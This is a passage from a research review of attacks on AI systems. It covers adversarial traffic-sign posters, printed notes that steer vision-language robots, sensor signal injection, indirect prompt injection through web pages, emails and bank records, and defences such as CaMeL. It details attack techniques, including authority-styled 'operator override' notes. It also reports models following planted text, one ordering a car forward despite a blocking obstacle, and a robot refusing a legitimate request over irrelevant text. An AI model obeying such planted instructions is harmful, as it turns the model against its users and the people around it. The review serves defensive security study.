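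Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, tested fake signs instead. (Ningfei Wang worked on both studies.) They used an image generator to design posters that look like logos or street art but that sign recognition systems mistake for road signs. Two production cars from leading brands displayed the false sign, either a 5 km/h limit or a "Children Crossing" warning, in 97% of runs. The team drove past each poster ten times on a sunny afternoon and cleared the car's memory between runs by driving away from the site.

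The researchers designed the posters on an open model, without access to the cars' software. Attacks designed this way can work poorly on other models. An older attack made the model it was designed on detect a stop sign in 98.6% of simulated images, but its success rate on seven other models ranged from 0.5% to 20.4%. The new posters had success rates between 42% and 100% on the same eight models.

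The posters that imitated a stop sign worked in 85.4% of frames on a sunny day and 47.8% at night. Ma and colleagues argue that a system with memory would be fooled every time, even at night. This fits the calculation above, but they didn't test it on a car in the dark.

The two studies are compatible, since the low figure is for hiding real signs with older attacks and the high figure is for faking signs with a newer one. Nobody has separated the effect of the newer method from the effect of the easier goal. Fake signs are probably the more serious threat, because an attacker who wants to remove a real sign can simply knock it over, whereas a poster that fakes one can go on a billboard, a T-shirt or the back of the attacker's own van. People may still notice the poster. Only 21% of the 121 people in a survey saw a real sign in the images, but only 41% thought the images were likely to appear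 in daily life.

### Written signs that steer robots

Some newer robots use a vision-language model, which takes in both images and text, to decide what to do next. These models can read text in images, so an attacker can try to influence the robot by placing written messages in view of its camera.

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) designed signs to mislead drones and cars run by such models. A second language model suggested short phrases, learned which ones made the target give the answer the attacker wanted, and used this to suggest more. A search program then chose a phrase and its colours together, using many images of the scene. Burbano and colleagues call the attack black-box, but their attacker can query the target model beforehand and knows its standing instructions. The attacker in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, who uses a poster,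 has much less to work with and cannot query the target.

The table shows how often two models gave the attacker's answer on images that the search had not used.

| Task | Attacker's goal | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL2.5, no sign | InternVL2.5, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone choosing a roof for an emergency landing | Land on the unsafe roof | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
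| Car choosing its next action | Take the action the attacker chose | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Drone searching for a police car | Pick the wrong car | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |

In the driving task, InternVL2.5 often gave the attacker's answer even without a sign, so adding the sign raised the rate of that answer by only 18 percentage points. Burbano and colleagues think GPT-4o was easier to steer on new images because it reads text better.

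The signs' wording mattered more than their appearance. In the landing task with GPT-4o, signs with well-chosen words in plain colours succeeded 25.5% of the time, while those with poorly chosen words in optimised colours succeeded 6.3% of the time. Optimising both raised the rate to 72.8%. Signs made for a single view succeeded 84.4% of the time on that view but 48.4% on new images, compared with about 71% for a sign designed for many views. Expectation over transformation addresses this same problem.

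Attackers can also skip the search. In *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) printed 20 short notes and placed them, one at a time, on a table where a robot arm was supposed to sort fruit and vegetables into baskets. They photographed the scene from above and asked three models to plan the arm's next move. Across 5,670 trials, including controls with a harmless note, the attacks succeeded 27.0% of the time against GPT-4o, 29.4% against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% against Qwen3-VL-32B. The harmless note never caused the wrong action.

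Notes that looked like ordinary labels, such as "Final collection point", never worked. Notes worded as if they came from an authority, such as an operator override, succeeded 57% to 80% of the time against GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on the user's command. Both models were most vulnerable when the command stated the full sorting rule. Samarakoon and colleagues suggest that an explicit rule gives the attacker something to rewrite.

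In 99.9% of the successful attacks, the model's explanation of its plan mentioned the note. These models had read the note correctly but treated a piece of paper on the table as if it came from the operator, so better vision wouldn't help. All the models in these two studies are well behind the best available in late 2026, and the exact rates may not hold for newer robots.

Covering all text in the image before passing it to the model stopped every attack. Telling the model to ignore written instructions in the scene cut the success rate to 6.7% for GPT-4o, 0.3% for Gemini and zero for Qwen. Having the same model check the plan in a separate call cut the rate to 4.1%, 2.9% and zero. But nobody had designed the notes to get past these defences, and other defences with results this good have often performed worse once attackers adapted to them.

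Preventing a robot from reading text would also make it miss real warnings. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) describes two cases with a physical robot arm controlled by GPT-4o. In one, the system ignored a handwritten warning about wet paint and went ahead with moving a toy rabbit. In the other, the words "stop look around" in a nearby artwork made it refuse a legitimate request. Two cases can't show how often this happens, but they show that the same system can ignore a relevant warning and follow irrelevant text. Self-driving cars have a similar problem because they should obey some signs held up by strangers, such as road workers.

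### From a wrong label to a harmful action

Most of these success rates are based on a model's outputs. Whether an attack causes harm depends on the rest of the system, including its other sensors, its memory, the controller and any human driver. In the tests on production cars, both teams recorded what appeared on the car's display, but not whether the car braked or sped up. A sign shown on the dashboard may only inform the driver, who can also see the road.

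In a driving simulator, the car stopped for Ma and colleagues' fake stop sign in all ten runs, but never for any of three earlier attacks. The system recognised one of those attacks as a stop sign, but only from close range, too late to affect the car's decision. If the researchers had measured only the system's labels, they would have counted that attack as a success.

Burbano and colleagues also tested printed signs against a small robot car while another robot blocked its path. Given photographs from the car's camera, GPT-4o ordered the car to proceed 87.8% of the time with a sign on the other robot and 92.5% with a sign beside it, compared with 4.3% without one. These figures count orders, not collisions. One of GPT-4o's explanations mentioned that moving forward could cause a collision, but then cited the sign as evidence that it was safe. In a separate flight simulation, a sign reading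 "Safe to land" led a drone to choose a hazardous roof over a safe one in 92% of runs. Without the sign, it always chose the safe roof.

Iranmanesh and Liu (2026), in *Not What You Asked For*, showed that a wrong label can lead a household robot to a wrong action in a simulated home. They put up a sticker with the name of the object the robot was looking for, where the robot would see it before the object itself. The robot picked up the wrong thing in 40 of 59 tasks, taking the sticker 37 times and a knife in front of the sticker three times.

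Memory made this attack worse because the robot stored the false label in its map of the room. In several tasks, it explored elsewhere for a few seconds and then came back for the sticker. Sign memory in cars protects against attacks that hide real signs, but a robot's memory can also preserve errors like this one.

This result is weak evidence of how often household robots would fail. The original robot's object detector isn't vulnerable to written labels, so Iranmanesh and Liu added a vulnerable component to represent other robots that rely on similar components. They also used only 59 of the 1,199 tasks, those in which the robot could already do everything except perhaps the final placement. The simulator moves objects into the robot's grip without modelling the physics of grasping.

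The table compares what each test counted as a success.

| Test | What counted as a success | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Athalye and colleagues | Wrong label for a photograph | Printed objects |
| Ningfei Wang and colleagues | Real sign missing from the display | Production cars |
| Ma and colleagues | False sign on the display | Production cars |
| Ma and colleagues | Car stops | Simulation |
| Burbano and colleagues | Wrong driving command | Photographs from a small robot car |
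| Burbano and colleagues | Drone diverted to the hazardous roof | Simulation |
| Samarakoon and colleagues | Wrong plan for a robot arm | Photographs of a real workspace |
| Iranmanesh and Liu | Robot picks up the wrong object | Simulation |

None of these tests recorded a full-sized vehicle doing something dangerous. That is partly because such a test is hard to run safely, so the lack of such a result is not reassuring.

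An attack can also cause a harmful action without causing a wrong label. *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), from the University of Florida, reports that black-and-white stripes can make a vehicle or robot misjudge its distance from an obstacle. A system with two cameras estimates distance by matching points between the two images, and repeating stripes offer several matches that look equally good. The system may identify the obstacle correctly and still brake too late. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) studies text in a scene that makes a robot's model reason for too long, a delay that can be as harmful as a wrong decision when the robot is moving.

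### Signals aimed at the sensor

In all of these attacks, the camera records what is there, but other attacks make the sensor itself report something false. A lidar measures distance by sending out laser pulses and timing their return. An attacker who fires matching pulses at it can make it report an object on an empty road. Some microphones turn specially prepared ultrasound, which people cannot hear, into a signal that a voice assistant recognizes as speech.

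Whether the system is still "observing" in these cases depends on what it is supposed to observe. One test is to imagine a perfect sensor of the same kind. A perfect camera would still record tape on a sign, so the tape attack would still work. A perfect lidar would respond only to its own pulses, and a perfect speech microphone would ignore ultrasound, so the lidar and ultrasound attacks would fail. These two attacks partly control what the sensor reports, which makes them a form of compromise even though the attacker never touches the system or logs in to it.

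Signal injection isn't input-only, but the attacker may be standing on the same pavement as someone putting tape on a sign. A threat model for a car on a public road should therefore include signal injection and list it separately. The two attacks also need different defences. A better sensor may stop false lidar pulses but won't help with a misleading sign, and training the vision model on altered signs won't stop false pulses.

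Some attacks that use light are harder to classify. Laskov (2026), in *Fooling and blinding self-driving cars in different ways*, points to a survey by Sandeep Gupta and Roberto Passerone that includes an attack using a flashlight to turn a 30 km/h sign into an 80 km/h one. Light falling on a sign is part of the scene, so this attacker is altering what the camera observes. Near-infrared light, the subject of *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025), is a harder case. People can't see it, but many cameras record it, and the light is physically present. It is reasonable to count this as altering the scene too, although a filter on the lens might block it.

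Touching the sensor is a clearer case. *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* (Laskov, 2026) describes an attack in which researchers in Munich place a special tape over a car's lidar or camera. The tape changes *h*, which belongs to the car, whereas tape on a road sign changes *u*, which the attacker is free to choose.

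## Attacks through text that a language-model system reads

The printed notes misled a robot arm because the model read them correctly and then followed them. Assistants that read web pages, emails and documents have the same weakness, and an attacker can exploit it remotely.

### Instructions and data in one sequence

A language model receives a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes how likely each possible next token is. When a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page, the software around the model joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of the page into one sequence. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *AgentSecBench*, write this as

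*z* = concat(*I*, *O*)

where *I* stands for the trusted instructions and *O* for the untrusted observations. The model computes every token of its answer from the whole of *z*.

Most software keeps instructions and data apart. If a customer types a command into the name field of an order form, a properly written program stores it as a name, because the program's code is fixed and the field only supplies a value. A language model reads instructions and data together as one sequence of tokens. The developer of an assistant can mark where a web page it reads begins and ends, or add a warning not to follow instructions inside the page, but the marks and the warning are only more tokens in the sequence. Alpay and Alpay trace the problem to attention, the calculation that sets weights for how much each token affects the others. Marks can change these weights, but nothing forces the page's influence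 on the answer to zero, and a developer would not want that, since a summary has to depend on the page.

An attacker who writes the page can therefore include an instruction that the model follows as though the user had given it.

### A page or email that someone else's assistant reads

Early work on prompt injection assumed that the attacker was the user, typing text into a chatbot to get around its restrictions. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) gave the first full account of indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker writes a web page or email that another person's assistant reads. The attacker never talks to the assistant, and the person harmed is often a user who asked an innocent question.

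An attacker can publish a page and push it up the search results, or plant text in a code repository for a programming assistant to find. Email is more direct, because the attacker chooses whose assistant reads it. A short planted instruction can also make the model fetch a longer one from elsewhere. When Greshake and colleagues tested the Bing chatbot, Microsoft's Edge browser let it read whatever page the user had open. They found that instructions on the page affected the chatbot even when the user couldn't see them.

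Greshake et al. (2023) planted instructions in text that a model would read, and demonstrated attacks on Bing's chatbot, code-completion tools and applications they had built with GPT-4. A successful attacker might extract private details from a conversation, send the user to a scam site or falsify a summary. An assistant that both reads and sends email could pass the planted text on to other people. The attacker didn't always need to script every step, because the model could work some of them out from a stated goal.

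The demonstrations are qualitative, so they show that the attack was possible in 2023 but not how often it worked. They also show that the attacker needs no gradients, no special skill and almost no knowledge of the model to write an instruction.

### Stating which text the attacker can write

"Content the assistant retrieves" is as loose a description of an influence set as NIST's "resource control". Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues (2026), in *Secure-CUA*, are much more exact. They study agents that operate a computer through its screen, and split each observation into a trusted part *o*ᵀ and an untrusted part *o*ᵁ. In the notation used for the car,

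*h*(*w*, *u*) = (*o*ᵀ, *o*ᵁ), where *u* can change only *o*ᵁ

On a shopping site, the buttons and field labels are trusted, while customer reviews and other companies' advertisements are untrusted. The attacker may control the text, images, layout and interactive elements in the untrusted part, and may know the agent's design, its instructions and any defence.

Choudhary and colleagues also assume that the attacker can't change the user's instruction, the site's own interface, the agent's code and parameters, the software that runs the agent, or the underlying browser or operating system. Anyone who deploys such an agent can compare these assumptions with their own system to see where the guarantee would stop applying.

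Suppose a shop owner asks the agent to copy a customer's review into a product's Description field. A planted instruction in the review might make the agent choose the Title field instead. Or a misleading advertisement might make the agent click in the wrong place after choosing the right field. A defence that only checks the agent's plan would miss the wrong click.

Alpay and Alpay describe the model as a component "exposed to an adversarial observation channel". Their attacker can influence retrieved documents and tool outputs but can't edit the developer's instructions or the model. Tool outputs are the results an agent gets from searches, databases and other programs. They are easy to overlook because a trusted database can return text that a stranger wrote.

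The benchmark tests whether an agent follows a planted instruction, reveals a secret belonging to another customer, or selects a forbidden action. Each attack has a harmless counterpart, and the score is the rate of violations with the attack minus the rate with the counterpart. The benchmark also records whether the planted text was still visible to the model after the defence acted. If it was, a low score means only that the model didn't follow the text on that occasion. The tests used two small models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, and looked for exact strings, so a paraphrased secret would not count as a leak.

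A benchmark can also accidentally give the attacker too much influence. In *Toward Metacognitive One-Shot Indirect Prompt Injection*, Hou, Hou and colleagues (2026) point out that Agent Security Bench adds the attack to every observation except the last and makes the attacker's tool available at every stage of the task, which inflates success rates. They let their own attacker add text to only one observation.

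### A complaint form, part by part

A bank might use an AI agent to handle complaints. The agent reads the form, looks up the customer's account, sends the complaint to one of six queues, and drafts a reply. It can also refund up to £50. The table shows what a dishonest complainant can change.

| What the agent uses | Who writes it | Can the complainant change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint text | The complainant | Yes, up to the form's length limit |
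| Attached receipts and photographs | The complainant | Yes |
| Name and address on the account | The complainant, through the account settings | Yes, in the format the bank accepts |
| Messages attached to incoming payments | Whoever sent the money | Yes, by sending a payment from another account |
| Dates and amounts of payments | The bank's systems | Only by making real payments |
| Agent's instructions and list of queues | The bank | No |
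| Refund limit and access to other accounts | The bank | No |
| Model, code and stored records | The bank and its suppliers | No |

The complaint text is an obvious route for an attack, but payment messages are another. A stranger could place text in a customer's record by sending a small transfer, and that text would reach the agent in a tool output from the bank's own database. If the bank labels its database as trusted, it has put attacker-written text in *o*ᵀ.

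The possible harm depends on what the agent can do and on who wants it done. A complainant may want an undeserved refund or a faster queue. A business named in the complaint might prefer a queue where the case stalls, but it can't write in the complaint field. If the agent can open other customers' accounts, a complainant could also try to extract their details. (Text that the agent saves and reads again later raises further problems, which belong with the question of when influence becomes control.)

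The complainant gets little feedback. They might see the reply and perhaps a refund, but not the other queues or how close the decision was. Every attempt also leaves a record under their name.

### How far one field can steer a decision

Two studies from 2026 measure how much an attacker can achieve by writing in a single input field. Both examine decision models, which choose from a fixed list of answers instead of producing free text. Companies use such models to route complaints or to decide whether an agent may take an action.

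*JevBreak* covers seven decision models and 240 records from 16 tasks, including customer support, legal clauses and security warnings. For each record, the researchers try to force every wrong answer in turn, which gives 990 targets per model. They count only records that the model classified correctly before the attack. They forced the chosen wrong answer in 31.6% to 99.4% of cases, depending on the model. Successful attacks took a median of 17 to 72 queries, with a limit of 256.

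They also measured how often an attacker could have full control over the answer for a record, meaning that separate attacks could force each of the wrong answers. This was possible for about 20% of records with the two versions of JEV, a commercial decision model, 77% with OpenAI's gpt-6-luna and 98% with GLiNER2.5, a small open model. Most of the JEV records where it was possible had short lists of possible answers. Of the 105 records with at least six possible answers, the attacker had full control of JEV's answer on only one or two.

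Other attacks often worked better than commands. Among fixed one-sentence attacks, a claim that somebody had already made the decision worked up to 57 times as often as an explicit order. A developer who tests only whether the model obeys planted orders could therefore wrongly conclude that the model is safe.

In *S1-EC* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the attacker adds misleading evidence, rather than commands, before or after the original text of one untrusted field, such as a ticket or a note. The attacker can't change the rules, the possible answers or the trusted fields. The attack program first tries attacks on 50 other tasks from each benchmark, using the model's scores as feedback, and records which kinds of evidence worked. It then writes one attack for each new task without testing it.

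Against the newer version of JEV, these attacks caused a wrong decision 71.99% of the time on average across four benchmarks. In 57.47% of cases, the wrong decision came with high confidence, so a rule that sends only uncertain cases to a person would have missed it. When Kaixiang Wang and colleagues put decision models inside complete agents, up to 24.00% of attacks led to an actual violation, a lower rate which suggests that a wrong decision often does no damage later.

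*JevBreak* reports much less control over JEV than *S1-EC* does, but the results don't conflict, because *JevBreak* counts only one particular wrong answer as a success and *S1-EC* counts any error. In the bank's case, the *JevBreak* measure is closer to what a complainant wants, because five of the six queues may be wrong and only one of those five useful to the complainant.

Both attackers also know more than a real complainant would. The attacker in *JevBreak* sees a probability for each answer after every query, and the program in *S1-EC* reads the rules and the list of possible answers before it writes. A complainant without this information would probably do worse, but an employee could leak the rules, and some organisations publish theirs.

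### Success rates and the number of attempts

AI companies publish a system card with each major model, and many cards now include success rates for prompt injection. These rates are hard to interpret without the number of attempts, as the figures for Opus 4.5 showed. VentureBeat reported the figures for Claude Opus 4.6 from Anthropic's February 2026 card, and Digital Applied (2026) reported those for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 from the June 2026 card. The last two rows come from the Google DeepMind study of automated attackers described earlier.

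| Model and setting | Attempts allowed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, coding, no added safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no added safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8, coding | 200 per scenario | 2.09% |
| Fable 5, coding | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
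| Gemini 4 Argon, misuse of tools | 150 | 13% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, misuse of tools | Up to 320 | 34% |

How often attacks succeed depends as much on the setting as on the model. Opus 4.6 withstood every attack in a restricted coding environment but usually failed when it worked through a graphical interface and the attacker had 200 attempts. Opus 4.8 had a higher attack success rate in coding, but this doesn't prove that the newer model was weaker, because the attacks may have improved.

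It's also risky to extrapolate from a single attempt. Attacks on the graphical interface still failed in 21.4% of cases after 200 attempts. If each attempt had independently had a 17.8% chance of success, at least one of the 200 would almost always have succeeded, so some situations were probably much harder to attack than others.

Readers also need to know what a percentage counts. If 0.41% is the share of individual attempts that succeeded against Fable 5, an attacker with 200 attempts might succeed at least once in anywhere from 0.41% to about 56% of scenarios, depending on how evenly the successes are spread across scenarios. If it is the share of scenarios in which any attempt succeeded, the risk is 0.41%.

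Cross (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones. The failure rate was nearly 300 times higher when the instruction arrived in outside content than when it came from the user. The number of attempts isn't given, so these scores can't be compared with the figures in the table. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol.

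Outside tests show similar results, though companies that sell security services run some of them. Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems. PromptArmor says its *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of long office tasks, is the only benchmark on which any attack has succeeded against Gemini 4 Carbon. Neither claim includes the number of attempts.

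The Fable 5 figure predates Anthropic's newer models, including Mythos 5.2, whose card Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* in November 2026. Leading agents now withstand most single attempts in these tests, but an attacker who can make hundreds of attempts still often succeeds in some settings.

### What people have planted on the web and in email

Laboratory results don't show whether anyone uses these attacks. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) made one of the first large counts of the attacks on web pages (also presented in Khodayari, 2026). They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for nearly 4,000 phrases that suggest prompt injection. They then reviewed the matches, largely by hand, to exclude pages that only discuss it.

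Among 1.2 billion web addresses, they confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. The true number is higher, because the search could miss unusual wording, other languages and pages that show the text only to AI agents. Results from two search engines for internet-connected servers raised the total to 15,387. The table groups these by apparent purpose, and some instructions count more than once.

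| Apparent purpose | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Disrupting AI systems, mostly by making them output nonsense | 8,894 |
| Protecting personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Revealing that a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 |
| Overriding the task, with no clear further aim | 2,632 |
| Promoting a product, person or source | 1,521 |
| Stealing data | 13 |

Much of the planted text comes from website owners trying to keep AI systems away, not from criminals. Site operators, who control the whole page, planted 80.6% of the instructions found in Common Crawl. People who posted material such as job adverts and marketplace listings planted 17.6%, and commenters, who control only their own comments, planted 1.8%.

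Human visitors could not see about 87% of the planted instructions. Many were in headers that a web server sends before the page, and others used tiny or low-contrast text. The instructions also tend to last, as 65.8% of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier had a planted instruction in that copy.

Khodayari and colleagues then took 100 of the instructions and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them, once in each of four formats. Models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. Small models that received the page as plain text followed it in 8.0% of runs, while closed commercial models followed it in 0.6% of runs across all formats.

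The format mattered because plain text removes the signs that something was hidden. The success rate across all models was 3.9% for plain text and 1.1% for the page's original code. However, the code was often too long for the smaller models, so part of the difference comes from models that failed to produce a summary. In six cases, a model pointed out the planted instruction but still followed it.

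These rates come from tests that used crude instructions, tried each one once, and only required the models to write a summary. They give a fair idea of the risk an assistant might face from an ordinary page in late 2025, but they are a poor guide to how often a determined attacker would succeed.

Google scanned several editions of the same archive and found mostly pranks, attempts to influence search results and efforts to deter AI agents. Attempts to steal data or delete files were few and unsophisticated, but the number it classed as malicious rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Neither study covers most social media, where anyone can post text for an assistant to find.

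Security companies have since described attacks meant to make money. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports two campaigns found by Zscaler. In one, a site disguised as documentation for a programming library directed coding agents to pay $3 in cryptocurrency for a worthless licence key. In the other, a site imitated a cryptocurrency service and tried to get agents to treat it as genuine. The attackers had pushed both sites up the search results.

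Zscaler tested the sites on an agent running 26 models. Four models made the payment. Two others rated the imitation service as legitimate, but only when they had no link to the real service for comparison. The report does not give the number of attempts, and the models ran in Zscaler's own test environment, so the result shows only that the campaigns could work.

*Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes messages that Barracuda, an email security company, found targeting both the recipient and the recipient's assistant. The visible part carries a password-protected attachment. Hidden text is meant to make the assistant's summary present the message as genuine or urgent, which could lead the user to return to an email they had ignored. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

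In August 2026, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for attacking agents this way. Zscaler and Barracuda both sell protection against such attacks, and neither company's report gives a number of victims. Together with Google's figures, the two reports are good evidence that criminals have started attempting these attacks, but not of how much they have gained.

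### Training the model or limiting what text can cause

One remedy is to train the model not to follow instructions in outside content. The other is to limit what can happen if the model does follow them. Most developers use some of each, but they disagree about which to rely on more.

Recent models provide the best evidence that training works as a defense. Attack success in coding fell from 2.09% for Opus 4.8 to 0.41% for Fable 5 with the same number of attempts, and Gemini 4 Argon withstood far more attacks than the other models Google DeepMind tested. Training also doesn't restrict what the agent can read or which tasks it can do. But it offers no guarantee, and a model trained against known attacks can fail against new ones, as MetaSecAlign did.

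Training agents on more attacks may not protect them better. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands* (Zorz, 2026) reports research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. A large collection of attacks may contain thousands of slight variations of the same attack. KataGo's training against the ring attack had a similar weakness.

CaMeL (2025), by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, is the best-known defense that limits what untrusted text can make a system do. One part of CaMeL writes a program for the task using only trusted information, and a separate part processes the untrusted data. That data can supply values to the program but can't change the program itself.

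This is awkward for an agent that works through a screen, because nobody can plan every click before seeing the pages. Choudhary and colleagues therefore plan one action at a time:

1. The software covers the untrusted parts of the screen with labelled placeholders.
2. A model that sees only the covered screen writes a short program for the next action. The program fixes what to ask about the hidden content and how to use each answer.
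3. A separate model reads the hidden content and answers those questions, but can't act.
4. The software runs the program, which produces one action.
5. The agent uses the covered screen to find where to click.

In the shop owner's task, the review can determine what the agent types but not which field it types in. A misleading advertisement can't change where the agent clicks either, because the model that locates the field doesn't receive the advertisement as input.

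In tests on 400 ordinary tasks on copies of websites, with three leading models and five runs of each task, the protection reduced task completion only slightly. The protected agent completed 53.55% of the tasks, compared with 55.12% for an unprotected agent and 13.17% for a version of CaMeL adapted to screens. None of these runs included an attack, so the claim that the agent is secure rests on a proof, which assumes that the software labels all attacker-controlled content as untrusted.

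Another extension, Multi-CaMeL, covers agents that pass work to one another. EconoTimes' *Multi-CaMeL Records 0% Attack Success in AI Agent Benchmark* (2026) reports that no attack succeeded in one benchmark, but that in another, agents using Multi-CaMeL completed 3.2 percentage points fewer tasks than when each had its own safeguards.

Correct labels are harder to get on the open web. In their experiments, Choudhary and colleagues trust content from the website's developer and distrust content from third parties, which makes sense for a shop owner using the shop's own software. But site operators wrote four-fifths of the planted instructions in Common Crawl, and this rule would label all of them trusted. An agent that visits unfamiliar sites has to treat the whole page as untrusted, which leaves it much less trusted information to plan with.

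Limits on the output also help less when the untrusted text is the evidence for the decision. A decision model can only return an answer from the operator's list, but the list doesn't stop attackers from influencing which answer it returns, and attackers in *JevBreak* could often choose it. Against gpt-6-luna, they succeeded 88.2% of the time through the interface restricted to listed answers, 76.5% through an ordinary chat interface, and 59.9% when the model reasoned before answering.

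The two remedies can work together. Alpay and Alpay derive a limit on the chance that an attack leads to a forbidden action:

risk ≤ *r* · (*q* · *p* + (1 − *q*) · *δ*)

Here *q* is the chance that the planted text gets past the filters, *p* the chance that the model then follows it, *δ* the chance that the model proposes the forbidden action without seeing the text, and *r* the chance that a final check misses it. Filters reduce *q*, training reduces *p*, and permissions reduce *r*. If a fifth of attacks get past the filters, the model follows 3% of those, the final check misses 5% of forbidden actions, and *δ* is close to zero, then about 3 attacks in 10,000 succeed. An attacker who knows the check would aim for actions it tends to miss, so *r* has to be measured in tests against such an attacker.

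For the final check, TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* recommends that ordinary program code compare every tool call with the user's permissions, and that a person approve payments, data exports and deletions. The bank could let the agent open only the complainant's own account, which would protect other customers even if the model followed every instruction in the complaint text. Refunds are harder to protect because an undeserved refund of £40 passes the same check as a deserved one, so the bank has to limit the size and frequency of each customer's refunds.

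## Whether an attack works when it cannot be tried on the target first

Most published black-box attacks assume that the attacker can watch how the target responds and adjust the input hundreds or thousands of times. A customer who wants an undeserved refund from the bank's agent gets only a few attempts, and someone who hides text in a web page may never see a response. Their success depends on how often an attack prepared elsewhere works the first time.

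### How attackers use queries

If the target returns a score for each label, an attacker can estimate the model's gradient without knowing its parameters. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples*, did this by adding random noise to an image and checking how the score for the label they wanted changed:

∇*F*(*x*) ≈ (1 / *nσ*) Σᵢ *F*(*x* + *σεᵢ*) · *εᵢ*

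Here *F*(*x*) is the score for the label the attacker wants, each *εᵢ* is a random noise pattern, *σ* sets its strength, and *n* is the number of queries. Patterns that raise the score get more weight in the sum, so the result points roughly towards images the model would score higher. The attacker moves the image a little in that direction and repeats.

The table shows how much it takes to force a randomly chosen wrong label. CIFAR-10 is a set of small pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet is a set of photographs in 1,000 classes.

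| Task | Success | Average queries per image |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, all scores visible | 99.6% | 4,910 |
| ImageNet, all scores visible | 99.2% | 24,780 |
| ImageNet, only the top ten scores visible | 95.5% | 104,342 |
| ImageNet, image must still work when rotated by up to 30 degrees | 95.7% | 3,780,000 |

The last row covers only ten images, but it is the closest to an attack on a camera because a printed pattern has to work from many angles. An attacker who made one query per minute by driving past a sign would need more than seven years to make 3.78 million queries.

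When a target returns only a label, the attacker has no score to follow. The attacker usually starts instead from an input that already gets the wanted label, such as a real photograph of a dog, and gradually makes it look like the image they want misclassified, while checking that the label stays the same. Score-based and label-only attacks both now need far fewer queries than they once did, and NIST's figure of fewer than 1,000 queries includes label-only attacks.

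A strict limit on queries may not protect a product that anyone can buy. Ilyas and colleagues point out that the owner of a self-driving car could take it apart, feed images straight into its computer and measure the output. This attacker can run unlimited tests on their own car without access to the one they intend to fool.

### Attackers who get no response

Another *SoK*, by Fnu Suya, Anshuman Suri and colleagues, organises 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers from 2014 to 2023 by their assumptions, using four axes.

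| Axis | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Interactive queries | None, or some |
| Detail of the feedback | Label only, scores for the top few labels, or scores for every label |
| Quality of the attacker's data | No overlap, partial overlap or complete overlap with the kind of data the target learned from |
| Quantity of the attacker's data | Too little to train a useful model, or enough |

Suya and colleagues call "no interactive access" the most challenging setting, because the attacker learns nothing from the target before the real attempt. The attacker can reach the target only through somebody else, as when a criminal sends malware to a victim without being able to probe the victim's scanner first.

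Attackers who can't test an attack on the target usually develop it on a surrogate model that they build or download, then use it on the target. This is called a transfer attack, and it often works because models trained on similar data for the same task tend to share weaknesses. Attackers can improve their chances by fooling several surrogates at once, or by varying the input while they search for an attack, so that the result doesn't depend on the quirks of one model.

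Published transfer rates call for caution because most of the attacks without queries in the survey used a surrogate trained on the same data as the target, or on very similar data. None of the 164 attacks assumed an attacker with plenty of data that overlapped only partly, or not at all, with the target's. Yet Suya and colleagues think this may be the most relevant case in practice. Someone attacking a hospital's image classifier can easily collect a million ordinary photographs but probably can't get the hospital's scans.

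Research is also uneven on attacks that can query the target. Suya and colleagues built an attack that used the target's top score, but an existing attack that used only the label mostly did better. This is another case of hardness inversion, so it reflects weak attack methods rather than evidence that showing scores protects the target.

### Definitions of the no-box attacker

Bose, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Example Games*, gave a formal definition of an attacker who can't query the target. Their no-box attacker

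- knows a class of models, 𝓕, that contains the target,
- has a reference dataset similar to the target's training data, for example from the same distribution, and
- can train a representative classifier from 𝓕.

The attacker knows nothing else about the target and has no access to it, so they cannot query it. They try to alter the examples in a given dataset so that the target misclassifies them.

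The definition rules out feedback but allows any level of knowledge about the target, because the class 𝓕 can be as broad as every network of a general design or as narrow as the target itself. If 𝓕 contains only the target, the attacker knows the model completely and lacks only feedback, which is more knowledge than "no-box" usually implies.

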